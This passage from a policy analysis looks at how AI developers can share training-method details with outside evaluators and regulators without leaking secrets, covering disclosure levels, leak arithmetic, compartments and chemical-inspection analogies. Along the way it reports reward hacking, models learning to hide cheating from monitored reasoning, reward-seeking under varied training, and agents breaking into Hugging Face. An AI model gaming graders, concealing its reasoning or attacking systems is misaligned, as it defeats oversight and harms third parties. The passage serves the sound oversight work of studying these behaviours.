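| 12 months | 2.0 | 1.4 | 18 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 12 months |
| 4 months | 8.0 | 2.8 | 6 months |

Faster progress makes a year's lead more valuable, but it also lets rivals find any particular method sooner. If AI agents speed up every developer's research, a method such as replay might be worth stealing for only half as long.

#### Small refinements and rare breakthroughs

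A steady halving is an average that few individual insights follow. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress made training more than 10,000 times as efficient over ten years, or about 2.5 times a year, which is close to the rate in the model. But the combined gain from the small refinements they tested was less than tenfold, or roughly 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of computing power.

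A factor of ten spread evenly over ten years is only a factor of 1.26 a year. A leak of one year's ordinary refinements might therefore save the rival about $21 million on its $100 million run, instead of $65 million. This figure is rough because Gundlach and colleagues did not test every refinement, and frontier developers may have found better ones since.

A single large breakthrough stays valuable until a rival finds it or something better comes along, and then it may become worthless almost at once. A developer with such a secret can't assume that it will have lost half its value after six months.

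The 2012–2023 estimate also ends before the first reasoning models. It measures how efficiently developers train language models and leaves out much of what they have since gained from post-training and from using more compute to produce each answer. A leak of those methods could be worth more or less than the table suggests.

### How a stolen weight file ages

Suppose someone steals the weights of a model that cost $100 million to train. At the eight-month rate, a competitor could train an equally good model for about $35 million after one year and $12.5 million after two, even without cheaper chips. The replacement cost keeps falling but doesn't reach zero. By contrast, the methods behind the year's lead in the example above save a rival nothing after 12 months, though a rival that learned them early could have used them in several training runs by then.

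A stolen weights file may lose all its commercial value sooner than one might expect from its replacement cost. If another developer releases the weights of a better model for free, few customers will pay to use the stolen one.

However, a model that can help someone break into computer systems or build a weapon may still be able to do so years after better models have replaced it. A developer can reasonably stop guarding replay once its rivals all use it, and can decide when a cooling-off period should end by the same test. But it may need to guard an old weight file for as long as the model could do harm.

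## What overseers need to know about training methods

If a training method gives its developer a year's lead, the developer has the most reason to keep it secret during that year. That is also when an overseer most needs an explanation, because the developer may be the only one who knows enough to say what could go wrong. Once every rival uses a method such as replay, researchers will probably have published its side effects, and an overseer can read about them. How much the developer has to explain depends on what the overseer wants to find out.

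### Four levels of disclosure

| What the developer discloses | Example | Safety questions it helps answer | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | The model deceived users in 2% of test conversations | What the model can do, and how it behaves in tests | Proof that a level of performance is possible |
| A safety-relevant property of training | Training never rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning | How far to trust a particular kind of evidence | Often very little |
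| The class of method | Training returns to old text so that the model forgets less | Which failures to test for | A direction for its own research |
| The full training recipe | Every technique, setting and data choice | Whether the developer's account is accurate, and what it overlooked | Nearly everything except the computing power, the data and the tacit knowledge |

Developers often publish test results, but these describe only how one version of a model behaved under the test's conditions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

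Apollo, a safety lab that evaluates models, cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing a finished model just before release could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking deeper access to developers when it argued this, but the order of events supports it.

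Some safety-relevant facts about training can be given as a yes or no, such as whether it penalised a model for writing about cheating. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning to catch reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task properly. A model penalised for writing about cheating may have learned to cheat without writing about it.

Suppose a model cheats on ten of the thousand tasks that an overseer reviews. If training did not reward or penalize its reasoning, the model might mention each cheat 80% of the time, and the chance that it mentions none would be 0.2^10, or one in ten million. If training taught it not to mention cheating, it might mention each cheat only 10% of the time, and that chance would be 0.9^10, or 35%. These rates are invented, but they show why an overseer who finds no mention of cheating needs to know how training treated the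 reasoning, information that would give a rival almost no advantage.

Knowing the class of method helps an overseer decide what to test. An overseer who knows that training replayed old text will check whether the model recites private passages. In the earlier cost example, a rival who knew only the class still had to spend about $60 million to get replay working, while one who also knew the principle for choosing the text spent $15 million. Knowing the class can help a rival more when less searching remains. Outsiders learned little more than the class of method behind OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek published a working version about four months later.

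An overseer with the full recipe can also check the developer's claims. A developer might sincerely report that it never rewarded the model's reasoning, even though a bug had sent the reasoning to the grader along with the answer. Only someone with the code and the training records would be likely to find the bug.

### A fact that overseers and rivals both want

The mix of tasks used to train a model matters for safety, and knowing it would also help a competitor. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior a grader scores highly. The model may learn to do the tasks, but it may also learn to work out what the grader will reward and produce that, whether or not the developer wanted it. Researchers call this reward-seeking. A model that behaves well only to get a high score could behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading it.

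*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

A simplified example shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 practice attempts, and a strategy doubles in strength with every 10,000 attempts in which the model can use it. A trick that works on only one kind of task starts out 100 times as strong as reward-seeking. If the developer trains on only that kind of task, both strategies double ten times, so the trick remains 100 times as strong.

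If the developer instead divides the attempts among ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets 10,000 attempts and doubles once. Reward-seeking works on all ten, so it still doubles ten times, growing 1,024-fold and finishing about five times as strong as any of the tricks. The example assumes that a model which learns to satisfy one grader can immediately satisfy the others. If it had to learn to satisfy each grader separately, varying the tasks would help reward-seeking much less.

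*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a separate toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it starts out very unlikely. For each tenfold drop in that starting likelihood, the variety needed grows by a roughly constant factor.

Predictions like these still need testing on frontier models. The closest experimental evidence concerns the length of training rather than its variety. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continued.

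An overseer who takes the prediction seriously would want to know how many kinds of task the developer used, how much training went into each, and whether the mix was more varied than for the previous model. A very varied mix would be a reason to check more closely for reward-seeking, though not proof of it.

A rival would want the same information. Finding a good mix of tasks takes expensive experiments, and building a reliable grader for each kind takes work. The list of tasks would show the rival which ones were worth the effort. Even learning only that the new model trained on ten times as many kinds of task as the last would suggest where the developer expected its gains to come from.

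This conflict has already limited what the public can learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer matters for safety because a developer whose AI does much of its research might produce dangerous models sooner than anyone expects, but the evidence also shows how a leading developer works. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

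METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

### What evaluators and regulators receive now

Until recently, most outside evaluators worked at the first level, with some additional access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company gave testers models meant for public release by default, and more access when an evaluation needed it. Testers signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI had to approve their reports before publication.

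OpenAI's published contract excerpts treat "knowledge" about its technology as confidential, so they cover what a tester remembers as well as what a tester copies. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. None of the listed exceptions is a residuals clause, which would let testers use information they remember.

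Outside evaluators gained more access to AI developers during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In the autumn, two of the four offered more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. European regulators have the legal power to demand information.

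| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | EU regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Selected models, data, records and staff, depending on the project | Documents on request, and powers to evaluate a model |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in preset categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information | None, because developers must supply the required documents |
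| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, with limits that vary by project | Regulators must protect trade secrets |

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

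The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

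For the October study of research speed, however, Anthropic had a much broader right to redact any non-public information. The study may have begun under older terms. If the narrow categories apply to later studies, METR should be able to publish more of its evidence, unless those categories cover most of what matters.

Private evidence has also led METR to a different view from Anthropic's. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator who had seen only the public report would have found that criticism harder to make.

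#### The assessors at OpenAI

In September, Altman promised assessors employee-like access, but the November pilot is narrower. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Each assessor's access depends on its project.

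Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. One claim they are testing is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards, so they will see relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints and records of the model's attempts at tasks. Both projects give evaluators much more than test results and could show them at least part of the training mix, though neither involves the full training recipe.

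In the other two projects, Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see them.

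Apollo can't publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Apollo may speak freely only with staff on an approved list. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion.

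Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The list reduces the number of conversations in which a secret might slip out, but it also means that an employee with an unwelcome warning has to go through the company to deliver it.

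#### The EU's rules

Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU's AI Act require developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. It must also cover where the training data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it.

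Developers have to describe at least the class of training method and parts of the recipe. A developer that used replay would have to explain that training returned to old text, and why, but could probably leave out the exact threshold for forgetting. If the Commission decides to evaluate the model, it can ask for more, including access to source code under Article 92 of the EU AI Act.

Article 78 requires officials, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. A developer could use the necessity rule to argue that replay's settings have nothing to do with risk. Deleting the data doesn't erase what an official remembers, and the official might later work in the industry.

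The documentation duty applies to models that a developer places on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Apollo thinks some of the worst risks could begin with such internal use.

The public learns much less than any of these overseers. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored OpenAI zero on disclosing how it acquires training data. For its o3 and o4-mini models, the company had named only broad sources, such as the public internet, business partners and users.

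### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an evaluator with good formal access depends on what employees feel free to say. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the three had done.

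The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the reason given was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak added that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

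Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than company policy allows. The public statements don't establish whether that happened here, because they leave unclear what the three shared, with whom, and what they had permission to share. Balesni's work also seems to have involved outsiders other than METR, so the three cases may differ.

The dispute shows how hard it can be to separate a safety explanation from a secret. If METR asks an engineer why a model learned to cheat, an honest answer might include which tasks the model trained on and how the grader scored them. An engineer who isn't sure whether that is allowed has a reason to say less. The three researchers said they feared communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety at OpenAI. They have an interest in saying so, but the fear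 is reasonable even if OpenAI was right to fire them, because their colleagues can't tell from its statement what they are allowed to disclose.

### Whether overseers need the full recipe

The best argument for disclosing everything is that nobody knows in advance which parts of a recipe matter. Researchers already suspect that rewarding a model's reasoning during training is dangerous, so an overseer can ask about it. But an overseer with a fixed list of questions would have had little reason to ask about the mix of training tasks before anyone had connected task variety with reward-seeking. A developer that chooses which properties to disclose might also leave out the awkward ones, or be wrong about its own training.

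However, developers know their training recipes and still can't reliably predict what their models will do. OpenAI knew how it had trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the attack still happened. At Anthropic, METR saw a great deal of private evidence about research speed, but researchers at both organizations remained very unsure how to interpret it. Much of a recipe also probably has little bearing on safety. For example, knowing how thousands of chips exchange data is unlikely to help an overseer much in finding out whether a model deceives people.

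A training recipe is a poor guide to how a model will behave, but it is more useful after something has gone wrong. An investigator who knows that a model cheats can search its training for tasks that rewarded cheating, but can't say beforehand which files the search will involve. The recipe's weakness as a predictor therefore doesn't justify keeping it from overseers altogether.

Sharing a secret with overseers raises the risk of a leak by a larger proportion when fewer people already know it. If 50 engineers know how replay works and everyone is equally likely to talk, telling six evaluators raises the expected number of leaks by 12%. But compartmentalization might mean that only five people at the developer know the complete recipe, in which case telling the same six evaluators would more than double the expected number. The argument against disclosure is therefore much stronger for the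 whole recipe than for most of the individual ideas in it.

Unlike engineers, evaluators may work with several competitors at once, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose an evaluator learns about replay from one developer and then asks another whether it ever retrains its model on text the model has begun to forget. The question is a sensible safety check, but asking it reveals the idea to the second developer.

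If evaluators could look up any part of the training recipe when they had a reason to, that would address most of the reasons for full disclosure without requiring them to learn the whole recipe. It would not help with a danger that nobody thinks to look for. It would also fail if the developer could refuse important requests or limit evaluators to records it had selected.

The current pilots may show how often this happens. Transluce has said it will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If evaluators keep reporting that a missing dataset or setting left an important question open, they will have a much better argument for seeing the full recipe.

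## Ways to brief overseers that limit what can leak

An evaluator who reads part of a training recipe will still know it after handing back the laptop. Developers that brief outsiders therefore need safeguards for what people remember as well as for files.

### The argument about memory

The reasoning behind those safeguards has three steps:

1. Someone who hears a briefing on a training method keeps the idea.
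2. Nobody can inspect or erase that memory.
3. Protection must therefore come from what the developer says, when it says it, and what the person may do afterwards.

Overseers will forget much of what they are shown, but they can still remember the main idea. Someone who reads replay's settings once will probably forget them within weeks, and won't have the skill that engineers gained by running it. Forgetting therefore reduces the risk of showing someone a 50,000-line pipeline much more than the risk of explaining the principle behind replay, which anyone who understood the briefing could repeat a year later.

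The claim about inspecting and erasing memory is true, but it may matter less than it seems. Doctors and lawyers keep secrets even though nobody can check that they do, mostly because they are honest or want to keep their careers. Evaluators have an unusually strong reason to do the same, since one proven leak could end their access to every developer. That incentive probably protects secrets better than most technical measures, but it is weaker when a leak is hard to detect, and it doesn't prevent accidental leaks.

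An overseer could also have an AI model read the full recipe, so that no person on the overseer's side has it in memory. The overseer could install the model on a computer at the developer's site, let it answer a few agreed questions, and then delete the model. However, the developer might tamper with the computer, and the overseer couldn't easily check the answers without seeing the recipe. The method would work best for narrow questions, such as whether the written reasoning of the developer's model ever reached the grader.

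The conclusion also leaves out how the people who hear the secret are chosen and trained. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and shares the most sensitive only with staff who need it. When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

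METR also warns staff about less obvious slips. For example, a calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room. Telling someone that METR doesn't have access to a certain model is also risky, because refusing to answer the same question next time will sound like a yes. METR logs and reviews slips and near-misses.

These habits address conversation, which locks and encryption can't control. METR gives no figure for how often slips happen, and any that nobody noticed wouldn't appear in its log.

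### RAND's example of a compartment

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartmentalization with an invented company, FrontierOrg. One of its teams has a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' do. Dr. Chen works on another team, which decides what training data to prioritise. To do that well, Dr. Chen needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

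Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to a laptop. At level 1 of RAND's five levels, the company has good basic security, but any employee can still open the recipe. From level 2 up, Dr. Chen gets a summary of how efficiency varies with the data instead of the full recipe.

The higher levels mostly change how the company handles the summary:

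- **Level 3.** Each team's secrets form a compartment with a codeword. A researcher cleared for the recipe's compartment writes a sanitized summary that leaves out its techniques and settings. The company logs the transfer, and its monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before.
- **Level 4.** Two people have to approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and a hidden mark identifies Dr. Chen's copy.
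- **Level 5.** The teams work in separate, isolated facilities, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. A security officer reviews the summary, and two people supervise its transfer on removable media.

Overseers can't leak a method that nobody explained to them. If an overseer receives only a summary that leaves the method out, a thief who takes over their computer gets only the summary, and so does a rival who gets them talking at a conference. Encryption and separate buildings help protect the original documents, but they don't stop someone who knows the method from describing it.

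A summary can still hint at the method. Suppose the recipe includes replay, which saves 25% of computing power on varied text but only 5% on text about a single subject. Dr. Chen needs those figures, but a perceptive reader might ask why variety matters so much and guess that the recipe addresses forgetting. The person writing the summary may not notice the hint because the method already seems obvious to them. FrontierOrg could test the summary by asking a researcher who doesn't know the recipe to guess it.

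### The same example with an overseer

Now suppose the person asking is an overseer who wants to know whether the finished model will recite private text. The developer and the overseer might proceed as follows:

1. The overseer asks whether training could have made the model memorise some passages more than others.
2. A researcher who knows the recipe replies that the model saw most passages once and some as many as 12 times, and that nobody removed personal data from the repeated ones. The reply doesn't explain how the training program chose them.
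3. A colleague who doesn't know about replay tries to guess the method from the reply. If the guess is too close, the researcher rewrites it.
4. The developer supplies 1,000 passages that the model saw once and 1,000 that it saw 12 times. The overseer gives the model the start of each and counts how many it completes word for word.
5. A checker with full access compares the reply with the code and training logs.

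If the model completes two passages from the first group and 90 from the second, the overseer has found a privacy risk and measured it, but hasn't learned that the repeated passages were ones the model had begun to forget. Someone who got this information from the overseer would learn that the developer repeats some text, but would have to work out which text and why.

RAND's example has no equivalent of the last step. The security officer at level 5 reviews the summary, presumably to make sure it doesn't reveal too much, but nobody checks that it is accurate. Dr. Chen needs such a check less, because the two teams share an employer and a bad answer would probably become apparent when the new data failed to help. A developer, however, might benefit from misleading an overseer, who might never find out.

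The overseer also has a harder job than Dr. Chen, who knows what to ask. Someone who had never thought about repeated text might not ask the first question.

### What each measure protects

A developer can combine summaries with other measures. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured how many leaks each one prevents.

| Measure | Weights | Documents and code | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
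| Secure reading room | Strong, because the overseer can use the model without copying it | Strong, apart from notes and hidden cameras | Weak, because readers remember the main points |
| Summary by the developer | Strong, because a description contains almost none of the weights | Strong, because the originals stay with the developer | Strong if the answer doesn't depend on the method |
| Test run by the developer on request | Strong, because only results leave | Strong | Strong, although results can give hints |
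| Delayed briefing | Weak, because an old model may still be dangerous | Moderate, because code goes out of date | Strong for ideas with a short shelf life |
| Splitting topics among overseers | Weak, because overseers rarely need a copy anyway | Moderate, because one theft exposes less | Strong for a full recipe, useless for a single idea |
| Confidentiality agreement | Moderate, because copying leaves evidence | Moderate, for the same reason | Weak to moderate, because a breach is hard to prove |
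| Publication review | Weak, because reports don't contain weights | Strong against accidental publication | Moderate, because it covers reports but not conversations |
| Cooling-off period | Weak, because a thief can send a file at once | Weak, for the same reason | Moderate, because it delays use in a new job but not talk |

**Reading rooms** also keep a developer's documents off the evaluator's own computers. At OpenAI, for example, Transluce's staff will work on site with devices that OpenAI provides. Attackers may target an evaluator's computers. METR (2026) reported two security incidents in the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information,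 but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

**Tests on request** let an overseer learn about a model without learning how the developer trained it. The overseer designs the test, and the developer runs it and shares only the results. The developer could run the test on a different model or drop the worst results, but the overseer can reduce this risk by watching the run and repeating part of it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of embedded evaluators that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

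**Delaying disclosure** protects methods that rivals will soon find anyway, but it also keeps overseers uninformed while a model is new. A developer could tell them the model's safety-relevant properties immediately and explain the method six months later.

In the meantime, the developer could give the overseer a cryptographic hash of its training records. This is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one setting in the file would produce a different string. When the overseer later sees the records, it can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has altered them since the hash was made. The hash can't show that the records were accurate to begin with.

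**Confidentiality agreements** are more useful if they identify the secret. At level 3, RAND's framework includes a separate agreement for each compartment, with that compartment's codeword and handling rules. Someone who has signed one can't easily claim later that they didn't know the information was secret. In its suit against OpenAI, xAI lacked evidence that OpenAI's engineers knew the information was secret, which was a serious problem for its case.

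**Publication review** can be light or heavy, even with the same developer and evaluator. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's entire *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic's redactions to the later study of research speed were much heavier, and METR found some of them hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

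Reviews can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that is merely embarrassing. An overseer may need a fixed deadline to prevent long delays.

### Checking the developer's summaries

A developer can mislead an overseer by reasoning badly from true facts. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

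Reviewers could spot those problems because they could examine the argument. If Anthropic had given them only a one-paragraph summary of the survey's findings, they might have accepted it. For an earlier review, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Documents that staff wrote before anyone planned a review are especially useful, since nobody wrote them to persuade the reviewer.

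Spot checks offer a compromise. Most overseers would see only summaries, while a few checkers with full access compared some of those summaries with the original records. Suppose a developer answers 40 questions and four of its answers are misleading. The checkers choose answers at random, after the developer has written all of them. Their chance of finding at least one misleading answer depends on how many they check:

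| Answers checked | Four of 40 are misleading | One of 40 is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |

Even ten checks would make widespread deception risky for the developer, though they would usually miss a single bad answer. The checkers should therefore choose some answers deliberately, starting with those the safety case depends on most. The percentages also hold only if a checker who sees the records will recognise a misleading answer, which isn't certain when the subject is new.

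Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't normally make structured claims about safety that somebody could clearly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A checker can confirm that the model was trained on some passages 12 times, but not that "training was safe". Spot checks therefore work only if overseers ask for specific facts and the developer provides them.

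Cotra argues more broadly that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Spot checks don't fully answer this objection, because the public still has to trust the checkers, but they do reduce the number of people who need to know the whole recipe.

### Problems that appear only in the whole

Splitting topics among overseers reduces how much each can leak. OpenAI's current pilot, which Mowshowitz presents as four separate projects, already divides the work this way. The division probably has more to do with the assessors' different skills than with secrecy, but it also means no single assessor sees everything.

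Briefing each overseer on only one stage of training can hide a danger created by two decisions that each look harmless. Suppose one overseer studies reinforcement learning and correctly reports that it never penalised the model for writing about cheating. Another studies the data for a later stage, in which the model learns from its own best transcripts. The developer filters out transcripts containing the word "cheat" because it considers them low quality, and the second overseer sees nothing unusual in this. Someone who saw both stages might realise that the filter teaches the model to leave cheating out of its reasoning, so the first overseer's report no longer applies to the finished model.

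A developer could reduce this problem by giving every overseer the same short outline of training. It would list the stages in order and the kind of behaviour each one encouraged, but no settings. Overseers could then ask each other about stages that might interact. The checkers with full access could also look for combinations, which may be a better use of their time than rechecking individual facts.

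Narrow access can also prevent an overseer from reaching a clear conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale, the safety group that criticised OpenAI's programme, said this could happen to Apollo. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to tell whether it found no problem or lacked the access to check.

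### What chemical weapons inspectors may see

International inspectors have faced a similar conflict for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects civilian chemical plants to check that countries comply. Those plants often use secret industrial processes. The treaty protects them partly through managed access, which lets inspectors in while the host limits what they can learn about secrets unrelated to compliance.

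The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules require inspectors to consider the host's proposals for protecting sensitive equipment or information unrelated to chemical weapons. Agreements for individual plants specify which areas inspectors may enter and how to store confidential information on site.

Within those limits, inspectors may go anywhere on the plant site, question staff, read records of declared activities and ask for photographs, according to guidance from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Escorts may watch all of this and can ask for copies of the information the inspectors gather. The host therefore knows what each inspector has seen, which would help it investigate a leak. The US Bureau of Industry and Security advises companies to identify their confidential information before an inspection.

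The treaty has more detailed rules for challenge inspections, in which one country demands a check on another at short notice. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings to inspect. It may also restrict chemical analysis to testing whether particular chemicals are present. A host that limits access must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that it is complying.

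AI overseers could borrow the last two rules. As with the restricted chemical analysis, a program could search the training records for any case in which the model's reasoning affected its reward, and report only whether it found one. Rivals want to know the mix of training tasks as much as overseers do. Under the duty to offer other proof, a developer that kept the mix secret would have to offer something else, such as letting the overseer design its own tests for reward-seeking.

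But chemical inspectors can often establish whether a plant makes a banned chemical without learning which catalyst gives the best yield. In AI, the fact that answers the safety question can also be the commercial secret. Chemical inspections are also shorter. A challenge inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, while Apollo's team will spend four months inside OpenAI. And the treaty binds governments, whereas a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily may be able to end the arrangement.

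#### How well it protects secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2017) has rules for classifying confidential information, releasing it and responding to alleged breaches. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW also planned a commission to settle confidentiality disputes and an annual report on how staff handle secrets. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

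There seems to be no reliable public count of the commercial secrets that inspections have leaked. Even a count of zero would be weak evidence that inspections protect secrets, because an inspector who described a catalyst to a friend would leave as little trace as an engineer who described replay. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, judges that the OPCW has successfully managed a range of cases in which countries fell short of their obligations, which is evidence that the inspections are useful but doesn't show that they protect secrets.

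The main US chemical trade association supported the treaty despite its members' worries about confidential information, which suggests that they found the risk tolerable. But they also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out. No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody had tested the most detailed managed-access rules in practice.

### Comparing overseers with staff who already know

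To judge the risk of briefing overseers, a developer has to consider the employees who already know the secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8% of the engineers who know about replay and 12% of evaluators join a rival each year, and that half of those who move in each group pass the secret on. Each engineer then has a 4% chance of leaking replay within a year, and each evaluator has a 6% chance. These estimates leave out leaks through conversation.

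If *n* engineers and *m* evaluators know the secret and act independently, the chance of at least one leak within a year is:

1 − (0.96^*n* × 0.94^*m*)

| Engineers who know | No evaluators briefed | Two briefed | Six briefed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87% | 89% | 91% |
| 5 | 18% | 28% | 44% |

If 50 engineers know about replay, the secret will probably leak whether or not six evaluators are briefed. Briefing them shortens the average wait for the first leak only from about six months to five. If only five engineers know, the same briefing shortens the average wait from nearly five years to less than two. A developer that lets 50 employees know a method therefore has a weak case for refusing to tell six evaluators, unless it can show that the evaluators are much more likely to leak it.

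According to the table, giving most evaluators summaries of a closely held recipe and only two checkers the full details reduces the chance of a leak from 44% to 28%, assuming that nobody can reconstruct the recipe from the summaries. The checkers would still add noticeably to the risk, so the developer and the overseers would have to decide whether better checking justified it.

#### Recruiting from the same pool

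The higher rate for evaluators is a guess, but there is reason to expect staff to move between evaluators and developers, because both want people who understand how to train and test frontier models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, used to be an alignment researcher at OpenAI.

Overseers and AI company employees also meet socially. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence standards for accountants and can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

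Those ties give evaluators many chances to let a secret slip, which is presumably why METR trains its staff so carefully for conversations. They aren't evidence that anyone has leaked one. Hiring only people without such ties would reduce those chances, but it would also exclude many of the people best able to tell whether a developer's explanation makes sense.

#### Cooling-off periods for overseers

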